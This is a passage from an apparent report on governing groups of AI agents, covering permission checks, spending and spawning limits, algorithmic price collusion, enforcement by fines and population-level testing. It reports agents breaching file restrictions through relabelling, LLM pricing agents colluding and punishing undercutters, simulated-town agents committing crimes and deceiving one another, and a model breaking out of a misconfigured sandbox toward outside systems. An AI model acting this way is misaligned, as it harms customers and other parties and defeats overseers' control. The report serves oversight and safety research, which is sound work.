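All 22 failures of the label check came in scenarios where an ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, could make it look shareable. The model DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them. The software that checked the original restriction stopped at least one forbidden attempt in each of 51 episodes, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the task by a permitted route. Only one agent made decisions in each episode, so the experiment tests permissions, not how a group reacts to them.

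### Money, time and new agents

A limit on each agent does not limit the group very well. If each of the forty agents may spend £5,000 a day without approval, together they may spend £200,000. A cap on the total fixes this but gives each agent a reason to spend before the others do. The firm could reduce the rush by reserving a small amount for each agent and sharing the rest. It should also test the cap with the wording the agents will see. In a separate experiment with four agents drawing on a shared resource, X found that stating the cap as a number changed how much they requested, although the cap was the same.

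Agents that can create other agents need a limit on their total number of descendants. If every agent creates two more, one agent leads to 2,047 after ten generations, including itself. New agents should also share their creator's budget, because otherwise an agent could get around its spending limit by creating helpers.

Time limits give a stuck agent less time to search for forbidden routes. But a limit that is too short can itself cause violations. For example, agents may skip bank checks because the harness cancels slow tasks.

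### Asking for help and stopping safely

OpenAI's agents had tasks they could neither solve nor abandon. An agent at the accounting firm should be able to return an invoice marked "cannot complete", with a reason, and have that count as finished work. Otherwise it has the same motive to keep trying as OpenAI's agents had.

The option to ask for approval has to be clear as well as available. In X's experiment, agents earned nearly as much for getting approval (nine points) as for taking the forbidden route (ten), yet those given only the short rule broke it in 7 per cent of episodes. Agents did better with the detailed rule, which explained that ordinary changes to a file don't lift its restrictions. An agent at the firm would likewise need to know to ask when a bank check is missing rather than try to resolve the problem itself.

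People also need a way to stop the agents. Switching off one agent may achieve little if others pick up its work, so OpenAI is building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type or every agent of a given kind at once. It is also working on ending evaluations automatically if on-call staff don't respond to an alert. An automatic stop is safe only if it leaves nothing half done. The accounting firm's software should treat each payment as a single step that either completes or never starts, so that staff don't have to work out afterwards which suppliers were paid.

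### Mixing models

Forty copies of one model are likely to misread the same invoice in the same way. A group of different models has a chance to notice the error because its members make different mistakes. Das and Roy (2026) tested this in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error*, using models from four families on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions and on tasks in a simulated household. Mixing models without further structure brought only modest and inconsistent gains.

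Accuracy improved much more when the most influential agents were also the most competent. When weaker agents had the most influence, repeated discussion made the group's answers worse and could eliminate a correct minority view. Agents gave the same evidence more weight if it came from a high-status source, especially when the evidence was weak or wrong. Das and Roy recovered much of the loss by making agents less willing to change their answers when the evidence conflicted with the source's status. A simpler precaution is to leave titles such as "senior reviewer" out of prompts unless the agent has earned the title on that task.

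### Is good training enough, or are good instructions?

All these limits would be unnecessary if developers could train each model to behave well in any group. Training has the advantages that it applies wherever the agent is used and can cover situations that rule-writers did not foresee. Models also differ in how they behave. In X's experiment, two of the four never exploited the misleading label.

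But models with such training still behave very differently under different rules. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, ran 33,924 games in which three agents had to contribute enough to reach a shared target. If they fell short, a rule determined who was eliminated: the poorest, the richest, a random agent, whoever lost a vote, or everyone at the end. Changing only this rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points in each of seven model populations. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) likewise found that rules on order, communication and exit could change group outcomes while the agents' preferences and payoff instructions stayed the same.

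The safest rule also depended on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for four of the other populations. A governor who switches models therefore can't assume that the old rules will still work. Newer models may do better in Chen's games, but training can't be enough even in principle. Two drivers with good intentions can still choose different sides of an unmarked road. A developer could train one convention into every copy of its model, but agents from another developer might have learned the opposite.

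Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that prohibitions alone don't bind agents under pressure to optimise. They had pairs of language models run competing firms that could raise their profits by dividing up the market. Severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs that had no rule. A written ban didn't reliably reduce it, but a system that detected and penalised collusion cut the rate to 5.6 per cent.

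Instructions can prevent unwanted behaviour. Agents under the detailed rule in X's experiment never attempted a violation. In *DPBench*, an instruction to take the forks in a fixed order ended Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlocks. Instructions can also do harm. GPT-5.1 agents eliminated the poorest agent in 81 per cent of one-round games when Chen's rule named it as the one who would be eliminated, compared with 22 per cent when the rule left the victim unnamed and the payoffs were identical.

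The difference probably comes from how much an agent loses by obeying and how easily it can recognise a breach. Taking forks in order helps everyone eat, and X's agents lost only one point in ten by asking for approval. Obeying the ban on collusion meant giving up profit round after round, and no single production decision was clearly a breach. Nobody has yet varied these two factors separately, so this explanation is still a guess.

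Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, make the best case for instructions. They want agents to check each consequential action against layered rules, then proceed, correct themselves or ask a person. This could handle cases that no filter recognises, but they accept that the same model may judge the same action differently on different runs.

Zero violations in 384 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.8 per cent. At that rate, a firm that pays 2,000 invoices a day could make 16 bad payments a day if every invoice offered the same temptation. There were also zero violations when software checked the original restriction, but the software would have refused the forbidden transfer however often an agent tried. That kind of check is better for payments the firm can't recover. For file names or the wording of a query, a clear sentence in the prompt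 is easier to add and good enough.

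## Changing what agents gain: incentives and sanctions

When harm comes from a pattern of acts that are each permitted, a governor can try to change what agents gain from the pattern. Price collusion, in which rivals keep prices high together, is one example. Software can't screen out collusive prices the way it can refuse an invoice that lacks a bank check, because every shop has to charge something and a high price may be legitimate. Collusion is the best case to study because researchers can measure the harm, what sustains it and how well a remedy works.

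### How pricing algorithms learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market of two firms that each left their prices to a simple learning program. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much profit to expect from each action in each situation. Here the action was a price, and the situation was the pair of prices from the period before. With 15 possible prices, each table had 3,375 entries. After every period, the program updated one of them:

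new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

α sets how fast new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Today's price is part of tomorrow's situation, so the table can record that a price cut now leads to a worse market later. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually came to rely on the table.

They typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. By then their profits were 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning settings.

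To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and observed how the other responded. For example, suppose each unit costs $1 to make and there are 100 potential customers. In their model, the number who buy from firm 1 is

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The table combines this formula with the average responses they found when both programs had settled on $1.78.

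| | Cheater's price | Rival's price | Cheater's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the cut** | $1.78 | $1.78 | $32.3 | $32.3 |
| **Forced cut** | $1.58 | $1.78 | $35.5 | $21.4 |
| **Next period** | $1.55 | $1.54 | $24.9 | $25.5 |
| **Competitive prices, for comparison** | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.2 | $22.2 |

The cheater gained about $3 in one period and lost more than $7 in the next. It then took smaller losses until prices recovered, usually within five to seven periods. On average, a cut from $1.78 reduced the cheater's long-run profit, which gives less weight to later profits, by 3 to 4 per cent. Across all the prices the programs settled on, more than 95 per cent of such cuts were unprofitable.

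When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, the programs could no longer punish rivals and priced close to the competitive level. They did much the same when future profits counted for nothing. Adding competitors also reduced the extra profit, though not by much, from 85 per cent of the possible amount with two firms to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

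Anagnou and Salge use these programs as an example of artificial agents with something like a norm. The programs settle on stable prices and punish departures from them, and identical set-ups settle on different prices. The norm benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

### Language-model agents need no such training

A firm could hardly let a program experiment with its prices for hundreds of thousands of periods, but language models don't need to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 periods and told them in plain language to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level, although the agents had no instruction to collude. A later version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

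The wording of the prompt affected how high the agents set prices. One prompt repeated that profit mattered most, while another mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues also reset some runs and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. The agent then charged substantially more, so plans to avoid a price war partly caused the high prices.

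These agents could signal only through their prices, but agents that can talk may be more direct. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two simulations in which agents cooperated on prices without being prompted to. In one, an agent tested higher prices and two others followed. In the other, the agents agreed from the start to fix prices.

The way a firm connects a model to its market can matter as much as the prompt. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where identical goods sell only at the lowest price, which should push prices down strongly. Agents that set a price every period using a full record, including their rivals' prices, could still keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents received summaries of their own profits and chose a spread of prices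 for the next 25 periods. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a firm connects the model to its market, as well as the model and the prompt.

Real competitors also differ from one another more than two copies of the same agent do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which differences matter, mainly using versions of DeepSeek-R1.

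| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that seeks quick profit | 10% |
| One agent with better data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three, four or five patient agents | 36%, 11% and 3% |

Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not protect customers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Differences in patience or data lowered prices, but by less when the model was stronger. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 57 per cent above the competitive level. Prices were still 36 per cent above that level when one agent was impatient, and 42 per cent above it when one had less data. A regulator therefore shouldn't count on variety among sellers to keep prices competitive.

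### High prices that nobody enforces

High prices alone do not show that agents punish one another. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested for punishment by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price. Both markets used the same random draws, so differences between them came mainly from the cut. A seller maximizing only its current profit would also respond to a rival's cut, lowering its own price by roughly 29 to 44 cents for each dollar. The paper therefore counted only a larger response as punishment.

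Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, matching a rival's cut almost dollar for dollar. Other models reached high prices through crude habits, and their results shifted when Tran and Yu changed only the currency unit.

A small model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high and never to punish. The same model learned to match price cuts when it was trained against a rival that kept undercutting it. Each version could earn nearly the full cartel profit when it played against a copy of itself. Only the version trained against the undercutter ever enforced that outcome, and it did so in four of nine training runs.

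These two markets would have the same price records but need different remedies. If nobody punishes undercutting, a new seller can undercut the others and keep the gain, so encouraging entry may be enough. If sellers do punish it, the newcomer will face a price war, so the remedy has to make the punishment ineffective.

Keppo and colleagues defend judging agents by their prices, because the harm to customers comes from high prices and nobody can see why a language model chose them. This is a good reason to act on high prices before anyone has explained them, but a weaker reason not to look for an explanation, since Tran and Yu's test doesn't require seeing inside the model. The test does require working copies of the agents, which their owners have but a competition authority usually doesn't.

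### A market with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether outside enforcement could break up collusion. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to make and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each sell products A and B. In a typical set-up, Firm 1 can make A for $40 and B for $50, while Firm 2 can make A for $50 and B for $40.

The experiment replicates a study by Lin and colleagues, in which each product's price was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the firms' combined output. Under this formula, the firms have a clear reason to divide the market.

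| | Firms compete | Firms divide the market |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 makes** | 47 of A, 27 of B | 60 of A |
| **Firm 2 makes** | 27 of A, 47 of B | 60 of B |
| **Price of each product** | $63 | $70 |
| **Profit of each firm** | $1,444 | $1,800 |

The firms can reach this division without communicating, if each drops its costlier product and sees the other do the same. But each is tempted to cheat. Firm 2 could also make 20 units of A, which would raise its profit to $2,000 for that round and cost Firm 1 $600.

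The researchers ran the market under three regimes:

- **Ungoverned.** The agents had to maximise long-run profit and had no rule against collusion.
- **Written principles.** The prompt also banned collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms.
- **Governance graph.** A public set of rules listed the statuses a firm could have, what would move it from one to another, and the penalties. Software enforced the rules, and each firm received a notice every round.

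The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The agents saw the last 30 rounds and kept notes, but couldn't message each other.

The score for collusion combined two measures. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms split it equally and 1 if one firm has it all. Specialisation is how much a firm's output differs between the two products, divided by its average output. The researchers compared both measures with their values under competition. In the example above, full division puts concentration 86 per cent above the competitive value and specialisation 267 per cent above it. The researchers rated collusion as severe, the top level on a scale from 0 to 4, if concentration was more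 than 80 per cent above the competitive value or specialisation more than 150 per cent above it. Slightly lower values also counted as severe if both measures reached them.

### How a firm moves through the graph

A detector, which is ordinary software and not a language model, checks each round for four signs: high concentration, high specialisation, firms changing output sharply in the same direction, and firms' outputs staying unusually close together. If it finds enough evidence, it opens a case. A second program then checks that the published rules allow the proposed change of status, applies the change and records it in a log that nobody can alter.

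| Status | How a firm gets there | What happens | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Active** | Every firm starts here | Nothing | None needed |
| **Warning** | The detector finds signs of collusion | A public notice, with no cost | The warning expires |
| **Fined** | The signs persist | A fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Good conduct or credits |
| **Suspended** | The signs continue for long enough | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension ends |
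| **Credited** | A fined firm uses a credit | A short period of rehabilitation | Return to active |

A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of improvement and can use it to lower its fine by one level. This gives a heavily fined firm a reason to change its behaviour.

The design rests on a simple condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected cost of that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round. A fine of 35 per cent of the $1,800 profit is $630, which deters a firm only if the chance of being fined is at least 56 per cent. If the fine equals the whole profit, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

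| | Ungoverned | Written principles | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion level (0 to 4)** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Average total profit** | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written principles had mixed effects. The average level of collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini agents.

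Over the 90 governed runs, the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no enforcement. Some firms kept incurring fines. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had lost more than $3,000 in fines, faced a penalty of all of its profit and had not yet completed a clean round.

### Whether rules need enforcement

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) conclude in the companion paper *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* that capable agents may treat written rules as non-binding, so governors have to make compliance the most rewarding choice. The experiment supports part of this broad conclusion, because the graph had a large effect and a ban had little effect on the same models in the same market.

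But the graph added feedback as well as penalties. Its notices listed each firm's current status, its progress and its next steps, including an instruction to "diversify across commodities". The written principles gave no such feedback. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

The detector also looked for the same concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms learned to reduce what the score measured, which might not help customers. Suppose each firm in the example made 27.5 units of both products. They would split each market equally and score zero for collusion, but the price would be $72.50, even higher than under full division, and each firm would earn $1,512, more than by competing. The detector might still pick up their matching outputs. Nothing suggests that the agents did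 this, but average profit is weak evidence that they didn't, because the fines also reduced it.

Other evidence suggests that written rules can work. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it. There were only five runs per condition, but the change is far too large to put down to chance. These agents only had to lower a price to comply. In the Cournot market, by contrast, the written principles banned specialisation but also told each firm to maximise its own profit, which a firm does partly by making more of whichever product it can make cheaply. An agent could reasonably have been unsure where efficient production ended and market division began.

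The evidence therefore supports only the claim that monitoring with penalties can work much better than a ban when agents lose out by obeying and breaches are hard to recognise. A clear instruction is still worth trying first, if someone measures whether it changes behaviour.

A two-firm market also leaves out much of what makes enforcement difficult. The detector saw every unit of output, and no firm could enter, leave or hide its sales. The paper lists larger markets, direct communication and attempts to game the thresholds as still to be tested. A fixed threshold could also punish honest firms. If making A costs one firm $40 and the other $70, the second firm's best choice under fair competition is to make none. Concentration in A would then be 1, but the graph's test for recovery requires 0.65 or less. The firms could meet that test only if the cheaper producer cut its output or the other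 one sold at a loss.

### When agents punish one another

The graph assigns punishment to software that gains nothing from it. Letting agents punish one another would remove the need for a central monitor, but in experiments some agents punish too much or punish the wrong agents.

Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve copies of one model repeatedly decided how much to give one another. Each agent followed a strategy it had written in a single sentence. After twelve rounds, the better-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous, GPT-4o agents became less generous, and giving often collapsed in Gemini 1.5 Flash groups.

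Vallinder and Hughes then let agents give up some of their own resources to punish others. The Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher than without it, while the Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. Punishment can easily leave a group worse off. If an agent spends one unit to remove two from another, the group loses three units, which only better behaviour later can make up for. These models are old, and their successors may punish more wisely. But since the effect differed between models, anyone governing agents should test punishment with the model in use.

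Punishment can also protect bad behaviour. Horiguchi and colleagues studied metanorms, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish cheats. When they prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful, almost all agents cheated in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheating were themselves punished. The researchers think the other agents saw such punishment as disrupting order. Because the prompt asked for extreme personalities, the study is little guide to how often this would happen in practice. But it does show why a governor should check whom agents punish before welcoming the punishment.

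At the accounting firm, this would be a reason to keep penalties with Leila, the head of payments. Suppose the agents do respond to a score, and that skipping the bank check earns 3 points, while checking earns 4 if the partner also checks and 0 if not. If everyone skips, a penalty will make checking worthwhile only if it takes away more than 3 points on average for each skipped check. If Leila's software audits one invoice in five, the penalty has to be more than 15 points.

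She wouldn't need to keep it that high. Once more than three quarters of an agent's possible partners check, the agent gains more by checking than by skipping, even without a penalty. The sanction is needed mainly to move the group from one stable habit to another. After that, a lighter audit could catch occasional lapses before skipping spreads again. None of this will work if the agents don't respond to the score, so she should first try the penalty on a few of them and see whether they complete more checks.

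### Changing the rules of the game

A governor can sometimes remove the reason for bad behaviour without punishing anyone. For example, high-frequency trading firms race to build ever faster links, and no firm can penalise another for being fast. Budish and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Anagnou and Salge, argue that the race never uses up the opportunities for quick profit and only raises the speed a firm needs to capture them.

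They attribute the race to continuous trading, in which the exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive, so the firm that reacts first to news takes the whole profit. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval and processes them together at a single price. Firms whose orders arrive within the same interval compete on price, and being first among them earns nothing.

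For example, the microwave link between Chicago and New York saves 4.5 milliseconds over the cable on a round trip. Under continuous trading, that lead can decide who trades first whenever news arrives. If the exchange instead held an auction every 100 milliseconds, few firms would build a new link, because the lead would matter only when news arrived in the last 4.5 milliseconds before an auction, or less than 5 per cent of the time.

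A fine on speed would be much harder to run, because the exchange would have to decide how fast is too fast, measure every firm's speed and revise the limit as technology improved. With batch auctions, the exchange doesn't need to know anything about the firms. But it has to be willing to change its own rules, and no firm can make the change alone.

The pricing experiments suggest similar changes. Memoryless Q-learning programs couldn't sustain high prices, and limiting what one seller knew about its rival weakened collusion among language models. Drawing on earlier research, Keppo and colleagues note that online marketplaces can also steer customers towards cheaper sellers, so that a price cut brings in more sales. Hiding prices from sellers is harder where customers need to see them, because a seller's agent can visit the same page. Restricting private data is more practical, and competition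 authorities have already begun to do so.

### What the law covers

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Competitors who agree to fix prices can go to prison, even if they use software to carry out the agreement. But firms do not break this law merely by watching one another and independently keeping prices high, which economists call tacit collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that their programs learned exactly this, and that competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements.

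The RealPage case concerned something closer to an agreement. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords shared private data through the software and used its recommendations to keep rents up. Keppo and colleagues describe the settlement as targeting the use of competitors' non-public information in pricing algorithms. Under the terms the department announced in November 2025, the software may not use such information to set current rents, and RealPage may train its models on that information only once it is at least a year old.

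The settlement targets the flow of information rather than the price itself. Keppo and colleagues see their data experiment as support for this approach, but the support is partial because their agents differed in how much they knew about a rival's past prices, and many sellers' prices are public. A settlement also binds only the parties to it, so other firms cannot learn from it what a court would decide.

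California went further in 2025 with Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

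Even so, the person suing must eventually prove an agreement or coercion. Suppose two shops separately buy the same language model, each tells it to maximise profit, and the two agents settle on high prices by watching each other's websites. California's definition might cover the model, but the shops would have neither agreed nor coerced anyone, so the main gap that worried Calvano and colleagues remains.

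Owners of such agents still have reasons to be careful. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm that discovers its agents are keeping prices high and leaves them running also creates evidence of what it knew. But Fish and colleagues also cite a law firm that advises clients not to disclose how their pricing algorithms work, in case regulators treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors. That advice makes it harder for outsiders to check the deployment details that Bichler and colleagues found important.

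The law also limits who could use the remedy from the Cournot experiment. The governance graph fined firms for how the market was divided between them, without proof that they had agreed to divide it. An American competition authority generally can't do that. The owner of an online marketplace might be able to, by writing the statuses and penalties into the terms that sellers accept. But it would need a detector that can distinguish collusion from honest specialisation.

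## Testing a population of agents and watching it in use

A rule for a group of agents may look sound but fail once the agents respond to it. Testing the agents one at a time can miss this, because each agent's response may depend on what the others do. A governor therefore has to test the whole group before relying on a rule, and keep watching the group once the rule is in use.

### A test for forty agents

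Suppose the accounting firm plans to move its forty agents to a new model. Leila, the head of payments, wants to know whether they will get into the habit of skipping the identity check on new suppliers. She can have copies of the agents process invented invoices in a sandbox, in six steps:

1. Choose the conduct to measure. Leila counts skipped checks from the payment software's records, not from what the agents report. She decides in advance that a run fails if agents skip more than 5 per cent of checks for a week.
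2. Run many copies of the group from similar starts. Each run begins with empty memories and a new random order of invoices.
3. Vary the number of agents and the mix of models. She tries 10, 40 and 160 agents, because conventions can change with group size, and leaves a few agents on the old model in some runs.
4. Add agents that persist in the bad habit. She scripts one, two, four and then eight agents to skip every check, and later removes them to see whether the others go back to checking.
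5. Run for long enough. Each run should include the end of a month, when work piles up, and continue for a while after the share of skipped checks has stopped changing.
6. Compare with agents that cannot interact. The same forty agents process the same invoices without messages or shared notes.

The last step shows how much of the habit comes from interaction. If agents skip 4 per cent of checks when they work alone and 30 per cent when they work together, interaction accounts for most of the skipping.

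The sandbox has to be secure, and agents need a way to exit tasks they can't complete. The UK's AI Security Institute once misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems, and set off a security alert.

### What sixty clean runs show

Suppose Leila does 60 runs and none fails. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all 60 pass is (1 − p)^60. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

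p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the true failure rate could still be about 5 per cent, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. If the firm restarted its agents every week, that rate would mean two or three bad weeks a year. The bound is roughly 3/n for n clean runs, so getting it down to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent samples of the conditions the agents will face at work. Sixty runs with the same model and prompt show how much results vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the prompt. If the wording of the prompt entirely determines whether the habit forms, and Leila tries six wordings ten times each, she has only six independent observations, and the upper bound rises to 39 per cent. In practice the wording probably matters less than that, but she will usually learn more from a new prompt or a different set of invoices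 than from another repeat.

Agents in the same run aren't independent of one another. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites research by Anthropic in which agents built on the same model made correlated choices. A run in which forty agents behave well therefore counts as one good result rather than forty.

### Simulated towns

Some researchers build simulated worlds to see how groups of agents develop. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools and could work, talk, vote on laws and commit crimes. They died if they went too long without energy. Every town had the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception, and the researchers varied only the model.

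The experiment was in the news again in November 2026, when *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) gave crime totals for the towns.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
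| **All four models** | 237 | 3 | 12 |

Which town did best depends on the measure. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, nearly all by agents that begged for credits while hiding the ones they had. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the published logs and concluded that agents apparently died from lack of energy, not from crime, so survival is a poor guide to how violent a town was.

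The mixed town is the most relevant to people who govern AI agents, because real agents will often meet agents that run on other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. However, only three of the ten characters ran on Grok in the mixed town, and some characters are more prone to crime than others, so a fairer test would compare the same three characters in both towns. Claude agents committed no violations in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one, which is too few to show that worse-behaved neighbours influenced them.

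Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found similar broad outcomes, but they report detailed figures from only one run of each. The towns had diverged within the first week, and the researchers hope that early signs could predict how a group will turn out. That remains to be tested, and the mixed town is a reason for caution because its crimes rose quickly and then levelled off, so extending the early trend would have predicted far too many.

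The company behind the experiment, Emergence AI, has a commercial interest in how people interpret the results. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Mishra, a journalist at Verdict, that companies need formal methods, which place mathematically provable limits on what agents can do. Emergence develops such methods. The experiment compared models, not safeguards, so it provides no direct evidence that formal methods work.

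### Repeating the experiment

Hyland-Wood and colleagues wanted to test safeguards in the same town. They could not get the original software, so they built their own version, CoordX World, and ran it 79 times with agents based on a newer Grok model. They had designed some of the technology they were testing, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and reported every run.

A single run can be misleading. In one set of five runs with identical rules, agents committed 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. The average is 52, with a standard error of about 23, so even a rule that halved crime would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

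Totals can also mislead. In the second of the four studies, a character called Anchor, prompted in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 90 per cent of the crimes. The other characters committed 39 crimes in five runs without enforcement, and 18 and 9 in two versions with penalties. With Anchor's crimes included, the totals were 191, 267 and 260, so penalties appeared to make things worse. A governor should therefore look at results for each agent as well as for the group, because the remedy for one badly prompted agent is to change its prompt.

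Simulated towns are good for finding ways a group of agents can go wrong and for checking whether a safeguard blocks a known action. They can't be used to estimate how often agents at an accounting firm will misbehave, because the firm's agents have different tools and haven't been told to start conflicts.

### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source environment from Microsoft that tests agents in a setting closer to ordinary business. Customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

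A customer gains only if the order meets every requirement. Suppose a customer wants a meal that usually costs $15, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The researchers value an order that meets these requirements at twice the usual price, or $30. If the agent places that order for $12, the customer gains $18. If it spends $12 at a restaurant without outdoor seating, the customer loses $12.

When agents received 100 search results instead of three, total customer benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they were shown.

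Agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. In a real market, this could push businesses to compete on how fast they reply instead of on price or quality. The result is less worrying if the competing offers were equally good, as they were in a related test of search order, because taking the first would not leave the customer worse off. A market designer could repeat the test with better offers arriving later, and then try holding all offers until a deadline.

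Designers can use the marketplace to compare designs like these before real money is involved. It provides less evidence about norms, because the agents did not learn from earlier sales and so could not develop customs. The models are also old, so designers would need to rerun the tests with current ones before relying on the percentages.

### What to log and what to look for

No test covers everything, so Leila also needs to watch the agents at work. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) recommends logging each agent's identity, the time, what it could observe, what it did, its messages and the result. Leila should also log what triggered each action and which version of the model and prompt the agent was using, because a change in behaviour caused by an update can look like a new norm.

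She should also log refused attempts. In CoordX World, software blocked every crime, refusing 124 attempts over eight runs, so a count of completed crimes would have hidden how hard one agent kept trying. Someone also has to act on the log. Signing and recording every action without enforcement made no clear difference to crime, although three runs per condition could have missed a small effect. Models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

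Three signs suggest that a norm is forming. The first is falling variety. Suppose the agents have four ways to deal with a missing supplier address: phone, email, look it up or return the invoice. A simple measure of variety is the chance that two agents, drawn at random with replacement, use different methods:

D = 1 − Σ p_i²

Here p_i is the share of agents using method i. If ten agents use each method, D is 0.75. If 34 agents come to use one method and two use each of the others, D falls to 0.27.

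Another sign is imitation, which Leila could test by hiding the shared notes from ten randomly chosen agents for a week. If those ten keep using a mix of methods while the rest converge on one, the agents are probably copying one another through the notes.

The strongest sign is a reaction to deviation, such as when agents correct another agent that does things differently or stop sharing work with it. Leila should also watch what happens to agents that report problems. In the second CoordX study, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them.

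### Deciding when to raise an alarm

A fixed threshold that suits one group may be wrong for another. Alqithami proposes comparing each measure with the group's own history, setting stricter limits in regulated fields such as healthcare, and weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed problems.

An extended version of the paper, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, gives a more exact rule. People first write down the norms they want as conditions that software can check, such as a limit on inequality. A harmful emergent norm is then a lasting pattern in which

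Pr(violation) > ε

even though no individual agent's policy calls for the violation. ε is the rate of violations that people are willing to tolerate.

This definition is easy to automate, but it covers only problems someone has thought of. It also doesn't require agents to maintain the pattern, so an alarm shows that something is wrong but not that a norm caused it.

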